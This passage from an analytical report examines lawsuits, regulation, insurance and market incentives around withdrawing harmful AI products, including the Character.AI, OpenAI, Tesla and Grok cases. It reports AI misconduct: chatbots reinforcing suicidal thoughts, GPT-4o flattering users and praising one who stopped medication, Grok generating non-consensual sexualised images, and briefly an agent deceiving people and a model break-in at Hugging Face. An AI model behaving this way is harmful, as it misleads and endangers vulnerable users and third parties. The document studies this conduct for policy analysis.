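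A developer can keep some of both advantages by hosting a model for several months before it releases the weights. It can still withdraw the model if users discover a serious fault during those months. This doesn't help with faults that appear only after someone has removed the model's safeguards, which is much easier to do with a downloaded copy.

### What remains after a system is switched off

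Even a developer or organisation that controls every copy cannot reverse a system's past effects by switching it off. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the term in the title for whatever a withdrawn system leaves behind that continues to influence an organisation or the people it dealt with. He distinguishes six kinds and gives a question for detecting each:

| What remains | Question for an evaluator |
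|---|---|
| Corrupted records | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Old procedures | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Lost skills | Could staff do the task competently without the system? |
| Unrepaired harm | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |
| Unassigned responsibility | Can the organisation name who is in charge of putting things right? |
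| Lost trust | Do outsiders distrust the organisation even if the system never affected them? |

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, and the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, more than a year after the authority last used the algorithm. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

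A parliamentary inquiry documented much of this, so the harm clearly outlasted the system. It is less certain how much of the harm the algorithm caused, because the inquiry also blamed the authority's conduct, and officials could have treated families just as harshly if they had chosen them some other way.

Frimpong's other example is weaker, as he admits. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on ten years of mostly male hires, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool after failing to correct the bias reliably. Recruiters had seen its ratings, so they may have picked up some of its bias, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

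Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for dealing with such remains. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system and preserves the outputs and decision logs. It then reviews past incidents and checks its records, procedures and staff for lasting effects. It gives people harmed by the system a way to challenge old decisions, and makes a named official responsible for the remaining risk. The last steps are to make the repairs, inform the public and keep the lessons for future purchases. Each step comes with documents an auditor could ask to see, such as a comparison of procedures before and after the withdrawal.

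No organisation is known to have tried the protocol, so there is no evidence that it reduces harm or is worth the money and effort. Parts of it have indirect support. Research since the 1980s has found that people who leave a task to a machine can lose the skill to do it themselves, which is a good reason to test staff before relying on them again. The Dutch case suggests that victims need a route to compensation, but the victims there waited even though a compensation scheme existed, so they would not necessarily have been paid sooner if officials had followed a checklist.

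Frimpong also recognises that a company has little reason to follow the protocol voluntarily, since it would be collecting evidence against itself. He suggests that regulators or large customers require it, and that the law give some protection to organisations that disclose their failures honestly. But if that protection is too broad, it could take away the victims' best evidence.

Preserving the logs can also conflict with privacy. For a toy like Kumma, the logs might include recordings or transcripts of children's conversations. An investigator would need these to find out what the toy had told children, but parents may want the company to delete them. In their letter to FoloToy, the senators asked both how long it kept transcripts and how it ensured that deleted data was gone from its backups. A company could give an independent investigator a sealed copy for a limited time and delete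 its own, but the protocol has no rule for choosing between keeping evidence and deleting it.

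## What lawsuits have changed

A user's chat logs are often the main evidence in lawsuits against chatbot developers. Many claimants are families of people who died by suicide. The first widely reported American case dates from 2024. Before then, developers had little reason to expect to pay for what a chatbot told someone, so the expected damages in the earlier inequality were close to zero.

### What a claimant has to prove

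A person who sues an AI developer for negligence in the US must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a harm the law compensates. To prove carelessness, claimants often need the developer's internal documents, for example to show that it shortened its safety tests.

Under product liability, the claimant has to prove that the product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect caused the harm. In principle, it does not matter how careful the company was. But many states consider a design defective only if a reasonable, safer alternative existed, so the same evidence often supports a negligence claim too, and most claimants bring both.

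Causation is hard to prove in suicide cases because a suicide usually has several causes. American courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else liable for a suicide.

Strict product liability does not apply to services or ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, holding that the information in the book was not a product. If a court treats a chatbot's answers like the text of that book, the claimant has to prove negligence instead.

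A free-speech defence could defeat both kinds of claim. The First Amendment to the US Constitution has protected musicians and film-makers from similar lawsuits. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led a 19-year-old to suicide. If a chatbot's output counts as speech, its developer could argue for the same protection.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a third possible defence. It protects online platforms from most claims over content that someone else provided. A chatbot's developer will find it hard to use because the model composes the answers itself. The defence is somewhat stronger for a service like Character.AI, whose users write the characters' descriptions and greetings.

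### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities or people users have invented. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with one of these chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

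Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Two months before the lawsuit, Google had hired both founders and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology and bought out its investors. Much of the company's value had therefore left it before any family sued.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, citing a long line of decisions that had rejected negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls these precedents a "mountain". The company also argued that its app was a service, not a product, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

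On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, but not where it was in the app's ideas or expressions, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains. A missing age check is a design defect in this sense. A cruel sentence from the chatbot is harder to classify, because it is an expression, but the company's training made the model likely to produce it.

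Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, and she let the claims against Google proceed (Free Speech Center). She dismissed only a few claims, including one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Futurism).

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the decision on speech a mistake. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses the words "at this stage", which left Judge Conway free to decide differently later. But *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The company might therefore have had to hand over internal documents and defend itself before a jury, even if an appeals court would eventually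 have sided with it on speech.

### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI first responded with milder restrictions. In December 2024, after two families in Texas had also sued, it introduced a separate model for users under 18, filters on the messages they sent and received, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. On 29 October 2025 it announced that, from 25 November, minors could no longer have open-ended chats with its characters. They could still read their old conversations and make videos and images.

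The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators, not to the lawsuits. This is plausible. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company and six others in September, California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. But a company being sued has a reason not to admit that the lawsuit made it change its product.

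The lawsuits also contributed indirectly, because journalists and legislators knew about the deaths largely through the families' suits. Garcia testified before Congress six weeks before the ban. This supports Goldberg and Zipursky's argument that reputation and regulation depend partly on litigation. The company could also afford the ban, since it estimated that fewer than 10 percent of its users were minors. The estimate relied on self-reported ages, so the true share may have been higher.

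In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several related ones. Other developers can learn little from the settlement. The parties kept the amounts secret, so nobody else can tell what such a death costs a company. The settlement also ended the case before a higher court could decide whether a chatbot is a product or its output is speech, and Conway's ruling does not bind other judges.

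Kentucky sued the company and both founders that same month (Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*), and Pennsylvania sued in May over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors.

### Bankruptcy and auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

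Character.AI said that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as 404 Media reported them. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

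The lawsuits probably hastened the company's bankruptcy. Companies that lose money can survive for years if investors keep funding them, but investors are less willing to fund one that may owe an unknown sum to bereaved families. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits can shut down a dangerous product, particularly since the product stayed in operation.

At the auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a permanent licence to some of the technology and some other assets for $20 million. Character.AI promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would continue without interruption and that minors' accounts and data would not go to the buyer. The bankruptcy court was due to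 consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the extent the law allows, so the buyer would not take on most of the old company's legal problems (Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). People with a claim then have to seek payment from the proceeds, usually after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The winning bid for the app included $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). With Disney's $20 million, that makes $44.7 million, while the company reported more than $50 million in debts (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

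Bankruptcy also pauses most private lawsuits against the company. A family that had agreed to a settlement but not yet been paid would have to wait with the other creditors. Claimants can normally still pursue other defendants, so Conway's decision to let the claims against Google and the founders proceed matters a great deal. State governments can generally still seek orders that protect the public, though they cannot collect money in the same way.

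Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). In November a coalition of states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited Federal Trade Commission orders that required WW and Everalbum to delete such models. Jones agrees and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. Deleting models would leave less money for the families, though, because models nobody may use are worth nothing to a buyer.

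### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 for negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They allege that the chatbot discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody acted, and that the company weakened safeguards and shortened safety testing before it released GPT-4o, the model he used.

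OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. The first point concerns causation. The last resembles the defence that a user misused a product, which is weak if the company could foresee the misuse. OpenAI's systems apparently flagged the conversations as being about self-harm, so it would be hard to argue that such use was unforeseeable.

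OpenAI announced changes on the day the Raines sued. It said it would update GPT-5 to be more reliable at calming users in a crisis and guiding them to help, and it promised controls for parents. The parental controls arrived about a month later, and in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to minors. The timing of the first announcement makes the lawsuit a likely cause, but 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before, and some of this work had probably begun earlier. GPT-4o stayed available to paying customers until February 2026.

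Raine's case is still pending, and others have followed, including seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025. Some of the later cases concern other kinds of death than suicide. In May 2026 the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued because the gunman had consulted ChatGPT. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication before a fatal seizure. Google faces a wrongful death claim over its chatbot Gemini.

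The shooting case will test whether a developer owes a legal duty to people who never used its product. Polinsky and Shavell's argument for liability towards strangers applies here, but causation is especially hard to establish because the gunman himself committed a crime.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over Tesla's driver assistance reached a verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

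Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking. The claimants replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had led them to trust it too much. An expert the claimants hired also recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it did not have.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Autopilot's design defective and its warnings inadequate. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, which made Tesla's share of the compensation about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

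The total is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. Under the multiplier formula described earlier, that multiple would suit a company that expects to be held liable in about 18 percent of cases. The jury did not use that formula, and nobody knows the real probability, but Tesla had avoided paying damages in earlier Autopilot trials.

The trial judge upheld the whole award in February 2026. Tesla had said immediately after the verdict that it would appeal. If an appeals court removed the punitive damages, Tesla would owe less than the victims had offered to accept.

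The verdict seems to have changed how Tesla handles lawsuits more than how it designs cars. Tesla settled at least two other Autopilot cases within weeks. The main changes to Autopilot's warnings came with the recall of December 2023, well before the trial, after pressure from the US vehicle safety agency. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the US and Canada. California had already threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars because the name was misleading, and Tesla also wanted to sell more subscriptions to Full Self-Driving. Either reason could explain the decision without the verdict.

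### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, while American judges are still deciding that question case by case. The directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and older products remain under a 1985 directive. A chatbot launched before that date can come under the new rules if its developer modifies it substantially.

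Under the directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and the loss of private data files. It excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A family in a case like Garcia's could use the directive, but the parents whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of fraud could not.

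A company is normally liable only for defects that existed when it sold the product. The directive extends that liability to later defects for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for instance through software updates. The manufacturer is liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A hosted chatbot always remains under its developer's control. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it.

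Claimants also get help proving their case. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose it, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

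These rules should raise *p*, the chance that a developer pays for the harm it causes. The directive also prevents a company from reducing what it owes a victim because a third party, such as a careless driver, contributed to the accident. In a case like Benavides, Tesla would have been liable for the full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive provides no punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for an injury than American juries do.

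Under the directive, judges deciding whether a product was defective must take any recall into account, although a recall does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise against a recall. That would usually be bad advice if the danger is real, because every further sale can create another victim with a claim.

### What insurers exclude and require

Insurers have begun to limit how much of this liability they cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy no longer covers injuries, property damage or defamation arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for any use of AI, in policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These exclusions are optional, so many businesses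 still have cover, sometimes only because their policy does not mention AI.

Insurers can cope with a large loss at one company more easily than with thousands of claims at once, and a fault in one widely used model could affect all its deployers on the same day. A toymaker or an airline may therefore lose its insurance because of a model it did not build.

Some insurers sell special AI policies instead. Munich Re and Armilla assess a model's performance before they cover losses from its errors, and the start-up AIUC requires an audit that includes tests for jailbreaks, false answers and data leaks. These requirements work best for faults that a tester can measure in advance, and few standard tests would show how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager over several months.

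An insurance exclusion gives a rich company like Google or Tesla more reason to prevent harm, but if a start-up without cover goes bankrupt, its victims may get almost nothing.

### Deterrence when a case takes years

The table compares how long the three main cases took with how soon the product changed.

| Case | Harm | Lawsuit | Result | Main changes to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement in January 2026 | Separate model for minors in December 2024; ban on open-ended chat in November 2025 |
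| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | Pending | Parental controls in September 2025; age estimates from January 2026 |
| Benavides v. Tesla | April 2019 | 2021 | Verdict in August 2025 | New warnings in December 2023, through a recall |

In all three cases the company changed its product before it had paid anything or lost at trial. Publicity and pressure from regulators seem to have had more immediate influence than damages. The changes were restrictions and warnings, and no court ordered a withdrawal, although Garcia had asked for an order that would have changed how the chatbots worked.

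Damages can deter a company that plans ahead even when they come years later. The $243 million verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a company that had foreseen the verdict on the day of the crash would have valued it at about $134 million. The delay cut the threat by almost half, but the low chance of losing a lawsuit weakens it more.

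A lawsuit can take so long that a start-up fails before judgment, which removes the threat of damages entirely. Character.AI went bankrupt two years after Garcia sued, and a case as long as Benavides would have continued for years after that. The founders and investors had received their money from Google before the first lawsuit, so they had less to fear from a judgment against the company. Suing the founders personally, as Garcia and Kentucky did, gives them more to fear than a larger award against a company that may no longer exist.

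## Where self-interest is not enough

The families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI could identify the product and the company that made it. Often nobody puts that kind of pressure on a developer. The victims may be strangers to the company, its customers may love the faulty product, a rival may be ready to take over the market, or the possible harm may exceed the value of everything the company owns. In each case, the inequality described earlier can favour continuing to sell a product that does more harm than good.

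### Grok and the people in the pictures

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to alter photos of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The requests multiplied on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

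Conger and colleagues had AI models classify 525,000 of these images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including images of men and children. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of another 20,000 images, most of them from before the peak.

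These estimates are based on how people looked in the pictures, so they don't show whether the people were real or had consented. The center also counted swimwear as sexual. But if a tenth of the images in the lower estimate showed real people without their consent, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

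xAI had little commercial reason to stop. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A woman whose picture Grok had altered could close her account, but this would not remove the picture, and she might never have had an account. French prosecutors even suspect that the controversy was "deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X*. They have not proved this. If they are right, *R*, the business a developer loses through a damaged reputation, was negative.

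X first responded on 8 January by limiting image generation to users who pay for premium features. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that the number of images then fell considerably, but that people without a subscription could still edit photos. The argument for the limit was that X could more easily identify paying users who misused the feature. But Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. The limit also gave users who wanted such pictures a reason to subscribe.

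On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers (DW). The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, and to 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. The reporters had often told Grok that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so xAI could probably have prevented much of the harm without giving up image generation.

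### Quick blocks and slow inquiries

Three governments acted while the pictures were still spreading. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed within a day. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, attributes this speed partly to the three countries' earlier experience of blocking websites over pornography, gambling or illegal sales.

The Philippines lifted its ban on 21 January, after five days, and Malaysia restored access soon afterwards. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes a Philippine official who said the authorities had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied. Indonesia restored access "conditionally" on 1 February in return for a written commitment from X, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The Reuters results, published two days later, suggest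 that the governments gave up their leverage too early, although the reporters did not test Grok in those three countries.

The British and European inquiries can lead to much larger penalties but have not produced a decision. The UK regulator Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January 2026. Three weeks later it concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, because the Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots (Digital Policy Alert). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, and it has not published even provisional findings. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

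The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

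Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs the AI Act's new ban on such image generators or should enforce the rules it already has. One practical advantage of the ban is that the Commission only has to show that users can readily get Grok to make these images and that xAI has not taken reasonable measures against it. It does not have to show that X's risk assessment was inadequate. A test like the one by Reuters would be good evidence on both points. Last week 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). That problem matters more for small apps made to produce such images than for Grok, which the Commission's AI Office supervises.

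X's restrictions on Grok seem more like a response to pressure than an attempt to protect the people in Grok's pictures. X acted within about two weeks of the surge, before any regulator had reached a finding, which a defender of self-regulation could cite as evidence. But by 14 January several governments had opened investigations and two had blocked the chatbot. X also made its strictest changes to Grok's public account, where outsiders could see the pictures, and left the private app largely alone.

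### GPT-4o and the customers who wanted it back

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the people at risk were customers, and many of them opposed the model's removal. The first withdrawal, which was uncontroversial, involved only an update from late April 2025 that made the model flatter its users. The updated model praised absurd business plans, and in one widely shared exchange it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began a rollback on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and finished it in about a day. OpenAI risked little by withdrawing the update and stood to benefit a lot, because the previous version was ready to use and the flattery had become a public joke.

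OpenAI's explanation of 2 May shows that market pressure failed to prevent the fault because users were rewarding behaviour that could hurt them. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. In trials before the release, users liked the new version. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' response.

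On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It wanted to simplify the product, not make it safer, though in its tests GPT-5 gave flattering answers less than half as often as GPT-4o. Many users protested, and some compared the change to losing a friend or partner. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it returned within days.

Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, who had used GPT-4o, sued OpenAI. In September the company began automatically passing sensitive conversations to a newer model, which restricted GPT-4o but did not withdraw it. In October it reported that its updated GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Paying customers could choose GPT-4o for another three and a half months. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026,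 saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Businesses could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

The cost of withdrawing, *W* in the inequality, was high in August because customers attached to the model threatened to leave. It had fallen by February because most had moved to newer models. OpenAI also faced more lawsuits by then. The timing does not show whether the lower cost or the lawsuits mattered more, and OpenAI mentioned only the low usage.

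The protesters had a serious argument. Most people who talked to GPT-4o came to no harm, some said it had helped them through loneliness or illness, and adults are normally allowed to choose products that carry some risk. A sudden withdrawal can also hurt people. When Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app Replika in February 2023, researchers at Harvard Business School found that users reacted much as people do when they lose a partner. Luka restored the feature for existing users the following month.

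This is a reason to withdraw such a product gradually. A developer could first close it to new users and minors, then give everyone else several weeks' notice and a copy of their conversations. It is a weaker reason to keep the product indefinitely. Strong demand normally suggests that people benefit, but the April update showed that users may rate a model highly because it tells them what they want to hear.

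### Two developers with the same fault

Developers often argue that withdrawing a model would only hand their customers to a less careful competitor. Suppose companies A and B sell similar models with the same serious fault, which takes six months to repair. Each can withdraw its model until then or keep selling it. If both keep selling, each earns $100 million but expects to lose $80 million through damages and a worse reputation, leaving $20 million. If both withdraw, customers fall back on the companies' older models, and each company earns $50 million. If only one withdraws, many of its customers leave for good and the company loses $40 million, while its rival ends up with $90 million.

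| Payoffs in $ millions | B withdraws | B keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| A withdraws | A: 50, B: 50 | A: −40, B: 90 |
| A keeps selling | A: 90, B: −40 | A: 20, B: 20 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by selling. If B withdraws, A earns $90 million by selling instead of $50 million by withdrawing. If B sells, A earns $20 million by selling instead of losing $40 million by withdrawing. The same is true for B, so both keep selling and earn $20 million each, although each would have earned $50 million if both had withdrawn. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The full outcome is even worse, because the table leaves out most of the harm to the public.

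If both companies face an expected fine of more than $60 million for selling the faulty model, each does better by withdrawing it, even if its rival does not. If regulators catch half of all violations, the actual fine has to exceed $120 million. If both companies obey, neither pays the fine, and each earns $30 million more than it would have without the rule. A developer can therefore sincerely support a law against something it is currently doing.

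If the expected fine is between $40 million and $60 million, each company prefers to do what the other does, whether that is withdrawing or selling. A public promise to withdraw can then be enough for both to do so, provided that each company believes the other and can check that it has kept its word. Below $40 million, a company would gain by breaking the promise.

The rule also has to apply to both companies. If B operates from a country that will not enforce the fine, A loses $40 million by withdrawing and many of its customers move to B's faulty model. The US order against Claude Fable 5 had this weakness, because it did not affect the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

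Developers take their rivals into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that such a pause would leave the field to less careful companies.

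But a developer can exaggerate this danger to excuse a decision it prefers anyway. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the prompts that Grok accepted, and there is no sign that they lost many customers as a result. If a fault drives customers away, selling while the rival withdraws may bring in less than $50 million instead of $90 million. A company that expects its rival to withdraw would then withdraw too. The dilemma is most plausible for faults that customers do not notice or that hurt people other than the customers.

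### Harm larger than any company can pay for

A catastrophe could cause more damage than even the largest developer could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become much worse. The developer would then pay for having risked a catastrophe, at a time when it could still afford to and the victims could still sue.

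Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million per year, but a developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million per year. The same flaw also has a 10 percent chance per year of causing a small accident. If a court would add $990 million in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected loss rises by $99 million per year, to the full $100 million.

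This works only if the precautions that prevent the small accident also make the catastrophe less likely. Weil would adjust the damages according to how much the same precautions reduce both risks. An agent that deceives people to complete a task suggests a wider problem with how the developer controls its models, while a medical chatbot that confuses two drugs may not. The break-in at Hugging Face is a plausible candidate for such damages, because a more capable model that did the same could cause far greater harm.

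Weil would drop the usual requirement of especially blameworthy conduct and make developers strictly liable for certain harms.

The most difficult step is estimating the risk. If the chance of catastrophe in the example is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the correct award falls from $990 million to $99 million, and no jury could tell these cases apart. Weil can answer that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one. This is a convincing reason to charge something for the risk, but it doesn't help a court set the amount.

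American constitutional law is another obstacle. If the small accident caused $5 million of harm, punitive damages of $990 million would be 198 times the compensation, far above the ratios the Supreme Court usually accepts. A legislature could create a separate penalty for near misses, but the courts might limit that too.

Such awards would also make concealment more attractive, since a developer could save $990 million by keeping quiet. A near miss without a victim might never reach a court. Weil acknowledges that the approach fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

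Weil's second proposal is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would want to inspect a model before agreeing to pay for its accidents. If no insurer accepted the risk, the developer could not release the model, so insurance would work like a licence from a private company. But some insurers are already excluding AI from ordinary policies, so a strict requirement could keep safe models off the market as well as dangerous ones.

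Nuclear power offers a partial solution. Each American plant operator must buy $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator may have to pay for another's accident, so they all have a reason to watch each other. But the law caps the industry's liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above that total. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and a common fund among them might not be much more financially secure than the companies themselves.

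### Licences, recalls and agreed pauses

Licensing would require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included one in a legislative framework that September. The developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, so the regulator would not have to prove afterwards that it was dangerous. Of the three remedies, licensing is therefore the best suited to harm that no company could pay for.

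It would also have helped with Grok, because a few dozen prompts like those from Reuters would have revealed the fault before the release. It would have been less useful for GPT-4o, where some of the harm came from attachments that formed over months. A licence to sell a model would not prevent an accident during testing, like the one at Hugging Face, unless the developer also needed a licence to train the model or run it internally.

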